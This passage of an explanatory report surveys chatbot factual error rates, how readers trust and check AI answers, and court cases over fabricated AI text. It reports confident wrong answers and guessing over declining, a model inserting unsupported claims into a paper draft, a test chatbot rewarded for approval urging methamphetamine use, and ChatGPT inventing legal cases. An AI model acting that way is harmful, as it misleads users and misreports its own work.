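These are not the error rates an ordinary user would see, because the questions are much harder than most of what people ask and the models could not search. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions, so models could have learned the answers in training. This doesn't seem to matter much, since across 86 models the average score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones.

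### Answers about the news

Journalists have run most of the large tests of publicly available chatbots with web search. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union, 2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about current affairs in 14 languages. Journalists judged the answers and found a significant issue in 45% of them. These issues included problems with sourcing and context as well as false statements, so an answer with every fact correct could still be counted if it credited the wrong article.

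Citations can make an answer look better supported than it is. Researchers at Washington University found that about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support in the sources cited for them. Some of those claims may well be true, but readers cannot confirm them by following the links, and few readers who don't follow the links can tell which claims are unsupported.

For an analysis published in August, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots harder questions, about fake images and false claims that were circulating online. It asked them both before and after publishing its own fact checks. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash all accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real. Grok and ChatGPT identified a video of a fire in Glasgow as footage of Tel Aviv. Four models, including ChatGPT and Gemini 3.1 Pro, said that a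 march held in September 2025 had taken place in May 2026.

The list of errors after publication is much shorter, which suggests that the chatbots often found the correction once one existed. But Grok continued to treat the human chain as real, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro continued to accept a fake photograph of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission. The results show that chatbots are least reliable in the first hours of a rumour, when people have most reason to ask about it. They don't give a general error rate, because Full Fact had selected the material because it was misleading people, and some of the Gemini versions were old.

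Chatbots did better on more ordinary questions. For its October 2026 benchmark report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood about any of the more sensitive subjects.

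The errors were less dramatic than in the August analysis. Some chatbots presented an old policy or figure as current. Others gave a rule that applied in one of the four nations of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all of them. Such an answer looks plausible because it is correct for some people, and a search for invented facts would not catch it, but a person in Scotland who follows an English rule may lose a benefit. Daily testing also exposed changes that a single test would miss. In a few cases, chatbots' answers were clearly inconsistent over time, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

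### Voting information before the 2026 midterms

American voters also have to deal with rules that differ from place to place and change between elections. The most detailed test of chatbots on this subject is *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation. In June 2026 the researchers collected 2,400 answers from six models about voting in ten states. They asked each model 15 ordinary questions and five leading ones per state, in both English and Spanish, with web search switched on.

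The researchers wrote a full reference answer to each ordinary question from official sources and classified the models' answers by hand. Of the English answers, 71% were accurate and complete. About 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were otherwise inaccurate. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the date of Election Day as November 4 instead of November 3.

De la Fuente and colleagues count only the outdated and inaccurate answers, 12% in all, as able to seriously mislead a voter. This is probably too low by their own coding rule, which defines an incomplete answer as one that is correct at its core but omits a required step, which could lead to a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or a voter being turned away. Someone who loses their vote because an answer left out a deadline is harmed as much as if it had stated the wrong one. The true figure is between 12% and 29%, depending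 on how serious the omissions were.

GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers in English 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Muse Spark scored between 61% and 66%. DeepSeek relied most on information about past elections, and 20% of its English answers were out of date. Every model did worse in Spanish. Overall, the share of accurate and complete answers fell to 55%, and the share of outdated or inaccurate answers rose from 12% in English to 18% in Spanish.

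The models were much better at resisting false claims than at explaining procedures. When a question assumed a false claim, such as that noncitizens were voting or officials were tampering with voter rolls, no model endorsed it more than 4% of the time in English. One likely reason is that journalists and officials have repeatedly refuted the famous election rumours, while a new identification rule may appear on a single government page. The researchers used a language model to classify these answers and checked 5% by hand.

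The test's error rates may be higher than voters would see. The researchers chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or past controversy. They also reached every model except Muse Spark through a developer interface, which may lack the instructions and election safeguards that companies add to their public products. They asked each question only once, so small differences between models could be chance.

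The same objection arose over a test that the Dewey Square Group, a consulting firm, ran for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises a report on the test by NPR, the American public radio network, from the eve of the vote. The firm asked seven chatbots real voters' questions. In October, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into turning up on the wrong day. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Claude and Copilot together produced three-quarters of the clear errors.

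According to NPR, Anthropic replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used Claude's developer interface. The nonprofit said it had found similar results on the public website, which weakens the objection. OpenAI also disputed parts of the findings. Microsoft did not contest its result and told NPR it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

Such errors are harder to correct when a chatbot doesn't link to an official source. When the States United Democracy Center, a nonprofit that works on election rules, asked ChatGPT and Google's AI common voter questions, the chatbots directed people to their state's official election website less than half the time. In chatbot-written voter guides, which list the contests and candidates on a person's ballot, the Washington Post found invented races, misidentified candidates and wrong congressional districts,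 according to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Are Making Up US Election Races* (2026). Some chatbots had taken misinformation from AI-written websites.

### Long searches and easy questions

Office work often requires linking facts from several documents, and a model can make a mistake at any step. For example, to decide whether a fund may buy more of a security, an analyst has to find the version of the fund's rules in force that day, the relevant limit in those rules, and the fund's current value in a monthly report. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and Zhipu on such questions.

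Sánchez built a "data room", a folder of invented financial and insurance documents, and wrote 41 questions about it. The models could search and read the files with software tools. Each model answered every question three times with only the relevant documents in the folder and three times with the whole collection. Accuracy ranged from 83% to 89% with the relevant documents alone and from 68% to 81% with the full folder. With the full folder, the models correctly answered 92% to 100% of questions that needed two linked look-ups, but 38% to 71% of those that needed five. Only seven questions needed five look-ups, so the last range is rough.

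The models also had to state their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. In the full folder, 72% of the wrong answers that came with a confidence score had a score of at least 80, and only 9% had one below 50. Sánchez later found that the grading program had marked some right answers wrong, for example because "$8.4M" did not match "$8.4 million". Under a provisional corrected scoring, the share with a score of at least 80 fell from 72% to about 50%. Sánchez warns against quoting either figure without saying which scoring produced it.

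Both models were still usually right when they were confident. Of the answers that each model rated at 90 or above in the full folder, 89% of those from Anthropic's Fable 5 and 81% of those from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were right under the original grading. But GPT-5.6 Sol put nearly all of its answers in that range, so its stated confidence hardly helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. No model declined a question, but the format required an answer every time, so the test cannot show how often they would decline in normal use.

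While Sánchez was using Fable 5 to help prepare the paper, the model presented accurate tables from the experiment alongside three unsupported statements about the paper, all in the same tone. One of these statements was that the paper had not tested long chains of look-ups. This single incident gives no rate, but it illustrates a weakness of the audits that mark each answer as a whole, because an accurate table can make an invented explanation beside it seem more credible.

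At the other extreme, a model can fail on questions that almost anyone could answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Google, tested 18 models on 544 such questions, built from ones that some model had previously got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a question counted as correct only if the model got it right every time, across repeated tries and close variants.

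So on roughly one question in seven, the best models made an error that a single try would often miss. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance but not its worst. Errors also add up over a long conversation, even when the error rate is low. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, a person who asks it twenty questions has a 46% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

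Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in this exam, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Most of the errors in Full Fact's August list also concerned a picture or a video. Checking whether a photograph is genuine is one of the tasks chatbots do worst.

### The trend over 2025 and 2026

The highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience has risen from 39% in November 2025 to 79% now. In November 2025, the best net score was 4.8, and only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero. The best net score is now 67, even though Artificial Analysis has since removed the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

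Models have improved less at declining to answer than at recalling facts. The top-scoring model answered about 31% of the questions wrongly in 2025 and 12% in 2026, but its hallucination rate was around half both times. It gave fewer false answers because its knowledge had fewer gaps, but it still often guessed where gaps remained. The Gemini 4 models' hallucination rate of 4% suggests that guessing depends largely on how developers train and tune their models, as one would expect if it is a response to how tests are scored. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found that models had become better at recalling facts, but that even leading ones still give "confident but incorrect answers at significant rates" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*).

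Progress on the news is harder to see. Tech.co's *Study: Half of AI Answers About News Contain 'Significant Issues'* reports that in early 2025 the BBC found significant issues in about half of the answers it tested. The broadcasters' figure of 45% that October was only slightly lower, and it came from more countries and languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims in the news. NewsGuard (2025) found that ten chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. In January 2026 the figure for eleven chatbots was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). That round used only ten false claims, so a few unusually persuasive ones could shift the result.

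Answers about elections have probably improved. In a 2024 test described in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, a majority of the expert raters judged about half of the answers inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2, for example, wrongly answered that Californians could vote by text message. The 2026 tests used different questions and rules, but their rates of wrong or outdated answers, 12% and 13.9%, are low enough that the difference in method is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

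## Do readers catch the errors?

A false answer misinforms people only if they see and believe it. Few people use chatbots for news, but many use them to look things up, and even more see AI-written answers above the search results without asking for them.

### Who sees AI answers

*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, a chapter of the *Digital News Report 2026* from Oxford's Reuters Institute, found that 10% of people in the markets it covered said they used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% in 2025. Only 1% called AI their main source of news. Weekly use ranged from 17% in the youngest age group to 5% in the oldest.

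National surveys give different figures for how many people get news from AI, partly because they word the question differently. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, asked 5,397 adults whether they had used AI for news in the past month, and 21% said yes, including 37% of those aged 25 to 34 (Ponsford, 2026, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*). In the United States, 15% of adults told the Pew Research Center in August 2026 that they got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, while 65% said they never did (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*).

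Using chatbots to look things up is much more common than using them for news. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) draws on surveys in nine countries, including Argentina, Japan and the United States. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) gives the report's main results, including that 38% of people had used generative AI to get information in the week before they were surveyed, up from 11% in 2024. Someone who asks a chatbot when postal votes are due would probably count that as getting information, not reading news. Surveys of news use therefore understate how many people could receive a false answer about an election.

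In the same survey, 57% had seen or used an AI-generated answer in a search engine in the past week. In Pew's survey, 59% of American adults said they came across such summaries often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025. Eddy (2026) notes in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that people may also have become better at noticing the summaries.

Many people search because they already doubt something. *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) reports that about 70% of American adults use search engines for news at least some of the time, and that common reasons are to learn more about a story or to verify it. People who do this may now find a machine-written answer at the top of the page. Google reduces the risk somewhat by turning off its AI Overviews for certain news searches, particularly those about breaking stories, on which chatbots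 are least reliable.

### Who opens the sources

People rarely click the sources an AI summary cites. For *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), Pew researchers recorded the web browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. On pages with an AI Overview, people clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits. That may be slightly too low, because the researchers counted only the first three sources. People clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to these pages, compared with 15% on pages without an overview. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview and 16% of visits to pages without one.

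Google tends to show overviews for longer searches and for questions, which might lead to fewer clicks anyway. The differences remained when Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for this, but only an experiment could show that the overviews caused them. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran one with 1,065 Americans, who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. In searches that triggered an overview, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks on ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for people who couldn't. The overviews thus reduced clicks by 38%, or by 39.8% in an updated estimate Agarwal and Sen gave in ProMarket. People without overviews were just as satisfied with their searches and found information just as easily.

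Click rates are a poor measure of whether people check an answer. Some people already partly know the answer, and others can confirm it from the headlines further down the page. If the 15% click rate on ordinary results pages is a guide, people also checked little before AI summaries existed, and the summaries seem to have strengthened that habit.

People say they would check sources more often than the browsing records suggest they do. In an Ipsos survey for the Association of Online Publishers, 34% said they would click at least one media link after a Google search with an AI Overview, and 26% of ChatGPT users said the same of a ChatGPT answer. Reeves (2026) presents these results in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* on behalf of the publishers, who lose money when people don't click.

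The evidence on whether chatbot users click through to sources is mostly self-reported. Across 27 markets in the Digital News Report, 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original news source. Only 9% used chatbots for news at all, so that is a little under half of those users. Those who clicked were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they wanted to verify the news or find out more about its source. So some users do check, but they are probably not typical, because people who use chatbots for news tend to be unusually interested in it.

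### Following a wrong answer

Researchers have deliberately given people wrong AI answers to see what happens when people don't, or can't, check them. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five such experiments with 3,132 people. Each person answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Such details rarely appear in text on the internet, so the model used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always made them up.

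In the third experiment, 812 people answered questions with or without access to AI advice. Half of each group earned ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one. The others had no money at stake.

| Condition | Declined to answer | Correct | Average confidence (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 17% | 28% | 29.6 |
| AI, no money at stake | 1% | 10% | 75.9 |
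| No AI, money at stake | 21% | 33% | 37.7 |
| AI, money at stake | 2% | 17% | 73.5 |

People with access to the AI were right far less often than people without it, and much more confident. When money was at stake, answering was worthwhile only if they were more than 50% confident, as on a benchmark that deducts one point for an error. The advice raised their average confidence well above that level, so they must have thought answering was a good bet. They asked for advice slightly less often when money was at stake (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4), which probably explains why they got more answers right.

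Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that people had forgotten about the money, so in the next experiment they reminded them before every question. People answered "I don't know" 8% of the time with AI available, compared with 41% without it. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as a search summary does, and it misled people even though they hadn't asked for it. Those without money at stake declined to answer only 1% of the time when they saw the advice, compared with 35% when they didn't, and only 7% of their answers with the advice were correct.

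These experiments measure how people respond when an AI is wrong, and cannot show how often it misleads them in ordinary use. Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the model would fail. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the hardest one but often answered the others correctly. People may also take more care over a medicine or a vote than over a film. But the result agrees with experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), who secretly varied how accurate an AI was. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, people who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither payment nor time pressure removed the effect.

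### Learning whom to trust

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested in four experiments whether people learn from experience how far to trust a chatbot. People first answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model for up to five minutes each and answered them again. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The fifth conversation showed how much people had come to trust it.

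In the first experiment, with 123 students, the researchers revealed the right answer after each conversation, and people learned from this. Across the experiments with such feedback, they followed a model 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, they followed the always-right model 38% of the time and the always-wrong model 48% of the time, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. People had apparently noticed nothing in four conversations that distinguished the two models.

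Trust was high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. In another of the experiments, which included feedback, people followed a language model's advice 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time.

The model had instructions to argue for one side, so the study is closer to research on persuasion than to an ordinary chatbot error. The questions also had counterintuitive answers, and people in a preliminary test got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. But feedback probably matters in everyday use too. Someone who asks a chatbot for directions soon finds out if it was wrong, while someone who asks about the result of a regional election may never find out, and could use the chatbot for years without learning how far to trust it on such questions.

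Across the nine countries in the Generative AI and News Report, 75% of people who had used AI to answer factual questions trusted the answers. In the Digital News Report, 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. People who distrust chatbots are less likely to use them, so this gap doesn't show that using them creates trust.

Users do notice some errors. Of the Americans who ever get news from chatbots, 57% told Pew that they came across inaccurate information at least sometimes. But surveys can count only the errors that people recognised, or thought they recognised. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had experienced hallucinations. Of this group, 58% said they had identified them by poor content quality, with remarks such as that answers were "inconsistent or simply wrong". Readers who rely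 on poor quality as a sign of error would miss a false answer that is well written and consistent.

### What makes a wrong answer convincing

The length of an answer is one cue that misleads readers. *What large language models know and what people think they know*, a 2025 paper by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, asked people to read a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, each with an explanation, and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. With the model's usual explanations, people overestimated its accuracy, and their estimates were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than the probabilities the model itself gave to its answers. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate.

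The confident wording of the explanations mattered too. The model had some information about its own reliability, but its default wording did not convey it. Sadi and colleagues likewise found that most wrong answers contained no hedge. When the tone is the same throughout, readers have to judge by other features, such as length, which is easy to see.

An AI system's explanations also affect what readers believe. Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2025) had 589 people judge 20 news headlines each with help from an AI system. Some saw only the system's verdict of true or false, while others also saw an explanation. Wrong verdicts with deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more than wrong verdicts alone. Deceptive explanations also changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. They were less effective when their reasoning was logically invalid,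 so readers were paying some attention to the argument. But that gives little protection against fabrication, because a reasonable argument can start from an invented fact, as in "The commission threw out 40,000 postal ballots, so the result is in doubt."

Readers also use the names of cited sources to judge an answer. In the publishers' survey of 1,000 people in Britain, over 90% trusted an AI answer if they completely trusted the source it cited. The figure was about 25% for a source they neither trusted nor distrusted, and about 10% for one they completely distrusted. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026) takes this as evidence of how much publishers contribute to AI products. It is also concerning because a citation shows only that the system linked to a page, and the page may not support the claim. The survey relied on what people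 said about their trust, so an experiment that put a respected name on a false answer would provide better evidence.

A page of search results shows several publishers who may disagree, while a chatbot usually gives a single account. The evidence is mixed on whether putting another source next to the chatbot's answer helps readers catch errors. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2024), Chenglei Si and colleagues asked 80 people to check factual claims using retrieved passages, a model's explanation, or both. People with the explanation worked faster and were about as accurate overall as people with the passages, but they relied on the explanation too much when it was wrong. People with both did no better than those with only the passages. When the model explained both why the claim might be true and why it might be false,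 people relied less on its mistakes, but they still did not clearly outperform people with only the passages. This suggests that readers need to be shown the disagreement, and that putting a source on the same screen may not be enough to make them look for it.

Convenience may matter more than any of these cues. In the Generative AI and News Report, 64% said a main reason they used AI was that it gave faster and easier answers, while only 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources. Many people probably accept an answer because it is good enough for their purpose and checking it would take longer than asking did.

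### Whether hedging helps

Cautious wording might help people catch a model's errors, or it might make them trust all its answers less, including the right ones. Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 404 people, who answered medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. The improvement seemed to come from following fewer wrong answers, though people still followed some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

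Steyvers and colleagues also found that when the wording of the explanations matched the model's internal confidence, people estimated its accuracy more realistically and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A general loss of trust could explain the first change but not the second.

Hedges help readers catch errors only if they appear mainly on wrong answers, and current models don't place them that well. A reader who rejected every hedged answer from the models that Sadi and colleagues tested would have caught only a quarter of the errors and thrown away a ninth of the correct answers. Adding "I may be wrong" to every answer would be even less useful, because it wouldn't help readers tell which ones to doubt.

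An expression of uncertainty can also make a false claim more believable. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), Matthew DeVerna and colleagues showed 2,159 people political headlines, half of them true, with or without fact checks by ChatGPT. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines but was unsure about most of the true ones. Overall, its checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas checks by human fact-checkers did. People became less likely to believe true headlines that ChatGPT had wrongly called false, and more likely to believe false headlines it was unsure about. A reader who would have dismissed a headline may take "unsure" as a sign that it might be true.

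That study used a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and a current model with web search would be unsure much less often. But people may still respond to unsure verdicts in the same way, and such verdicts should remain common for new rumours, because a careful model has little evidence about them. About a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them how reliable a news source is, so many users already rely on this kind of judgement.

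### When chatbots make people more accurate

People who follow a chatbot uncritically can still become better informed. Suppose someone who would get 50 of 100 questions right alone asks a chatbot that gets 88 right. If their mistakes are independent, following every answer corrects 44 of the person's errors and introduces 6 new ones. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that following AI advice is usually rational, which is why they needed questions the model would get wrong. Experiments of this kind measure only the harm from trusting a chatbot, because they remove the correct answers that normally make trusting it worthwhile.

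The best evidence for a benefit comes from *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere. In randomised trials, 2,858 people in Britain researched political issues by either talking to a chatbot or searching the internet. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by about the same amount. The result held across several models and issues, even when the researchers changed the models' instructions.

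This is more reassuring about well-documented national issues, such as immigration or climate policy, than about topics that few pages describe, such as a regional count or a new identification rule. An average over many questions can also hide a serious error on one of them. For example, someone could learn a great deal about the parties' policies but miss the vote because they got the wrong election date.

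Better models will make such errors less often, but the errors may also be harder to catch. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people stopped trusting a model only after they saw that it had been wrong. Someone whose chatbot has been right a hundred times has little reason to check the next answer, since the check would usually find no error.

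## What harm has fabricated text done, and who answers for it?

People have acted on false answers from chatbots, and some have lost money, customers or their health as a result. Courts must decide who should pay for a falsehood that nobody intended. AI companies often point to their disclaimers that a chatbot can make mistakes. How far a disclaimer protects the company depends on who relied on the answer, what the company could have checked and which country's law applies.

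### Invented references in professional work

In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, collects decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. In one of the earliest, *Mata v. Avianca*, from New York, lawyers for a man suing the airline Avianca over an injury used ChatGPT for legal research because their subscription gave them little access to federal cases. It produced at least six decisions that did not exist, with quotations. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the man's lawyers defended them and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written.

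In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He punished them more for defending the mistake after it was challenged than for making it. The client's claim failed because he had sued too late, so the fake cases mainly wasted other people's time and damaged the lawyers' reputations.

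Courts usually treat lawyers more severely than people who represent themselves. Lawyers typically face a fine of a few thousand dollars, an order to pay the other side's costs or a referral to their professional regulator. A self-represented litigant in Maine lost the whole case and had to pay legal fees, while a self-represented Australian who cited fictitious cases lost his appeal but received no further penalty. Most of the cases in the database involve people without a lawyer, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

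By November 23, 2026, the database held 2,334 cases, up from 1,455 in mid-May. But *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that new cases have fallen through the year, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a study in which specialist tools that search real case law still had error rates of 17% to 33%. An invented case is the easiest error to catch, because anyone can look it up. Hicks warns of arguments that quietly hurt the client, and few of those would reach the database.

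National counts vary with what people include. The barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 confirmed or suspected cases in the United Kingdom by October in his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems. In one, a £16 million dispute between two oil companies, a barrister built an argument on a ruling that an AI had invented. In another, which involved no invented citation, a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement that would make a judge weep.

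Some of these errors reach people who never opened a chatbot. The Guardian reported in November 2026 that a senior prosecutor in England had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search (quoted in guestposter, 2026, *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*).

Invented references have also appeared in official reports. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte delivered a review of welfare rules to the Australian government for about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist and misquoted a court judgment. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee and issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of GPT-4o. The same year, journalists at the news site NOTUS found that a White House commission's report on children's health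 cited seven sources that did not exist.

GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, checked the 4,841 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted for 2025. It confirmed about 100 invented citations in 51 papers, roughly 1% of those accepted. An invented citation sends readers looking for support that isn't there, though it doesn't make the paper's results wrong.

Disclaimers matter little in these cases because professionals vouch for what they sign. The lawyers in *Mata* had their own duty to check what they filed, so a warning from OpenAI could not have excused them, and the judge did not need to consider whether OpenAI was at fault.

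### Medical advice

In 2025 doctors in Seattle reported in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* that a 60-year-old man had come to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was unhealthy and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. Bromide was once a common sedative, and too much of it causes paranoia and hallucinations. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range, and he spent three weeks in hospital.

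The doctors never saw the man's conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It noted that context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the sentence that harmed the man may have been true. In that case, an audit that counted only false statements would not have flagged it.

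Under OpenAI's terms, its services are not meant for diagnosing or treating any health condition. A man who thought he was asking about food would have had little reason to think that warning applied to him.

Lists of medical harm need checking as well. Cottrill Research's *Real Life Examples of Risks Associated With AI Hallucinations* (2025) includes a therapy chatbot that told a user struggling with addiction to take methamphetamine. Researchers had invented that user to test how a model behaves after training that rewards it for users' approval.

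Andrew Bean and colleagues' Oxford-led trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, provides better evidence because it had a control group. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. Some people could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

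When the researchers gave the models the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

Much was lost in the conversation because people left out symptoms and the models mixed good suggestions with bad ones. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. The models are now old, and the participants were imagining an illness, so the figures may not apply to sick people using a current chatbot. But the trial shows why a developer can't establish that medical advice is safe by testing the model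 alone. It found no overall benefit from these chatbots, but it didn't find that they made people worse off.

### A company's own chatbot

A company has less excuse when its chatbot gives false information about the company itself. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. He did so, but Air Canada refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to the page that stated the correct policy.

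Moffatt brought a claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. He argued negligent misrepresentation, meaning that Air Canada owed him reasonable care but carelessly gave him false information, and that he reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule through the link.

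The tribunal rejected both arguments in February 2024. The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was right and another wrong. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The decision does not bind other courts. The chatbot may not have been a language model, since Moffatt used it before the release of ChatGPT and Air Canada gave no evidence about how it worked. The reasoning should apply to language-model chatbots too, because it depends on what the customer could see and what the airline knew. Air Canada had the correct policy on its own website and could have checked the answer against it. The chatbot's answer was a negligent falsehood by the test that Evans and colleagues proposed. That test is much harder to apply to a general chatbot that answers questions about millions of people.

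### False accusations in American law

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar installer, says it lost customers because of a false sentence in Google's AI Overview. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, the overview stated that the state's attorney general "has sued solar lending companies, including Wolf River Electric". The attorney general had not sued the company, which says that none of the pages Google cited reported such a lawsuit. In March 2025 a customer raised the accusation with Wolf River and cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that it was false.

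Google cannot easily defend itself by blaming the pages it summarised. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects American websites from liability for what other people post on them. But Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that it does not cover text that an AI generates.

Wolf River has to show that Google was at fault. In American defamation law, a private person generally has to prove negligence, meaning that the publisher did not take reasonable care. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. Despite the name, actual malice does not require ill will.

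*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) shows how hard it can be to hold someone responsible for fabricated text. In 2023 a journalist repeatedly asked ChatGPT to summarise a gun-rights group's lawsuit. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT wrote that the radio host Mark Walters was "defrauding and embezzling funds" from the group. The accusation was invented. The journalist did not publish it, but Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

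In May 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, sets out the judge's three reasons. A reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Walters had shown neither negligence nor actual malice, and as a public figure he had to show actual malice. He also could not show any damage.

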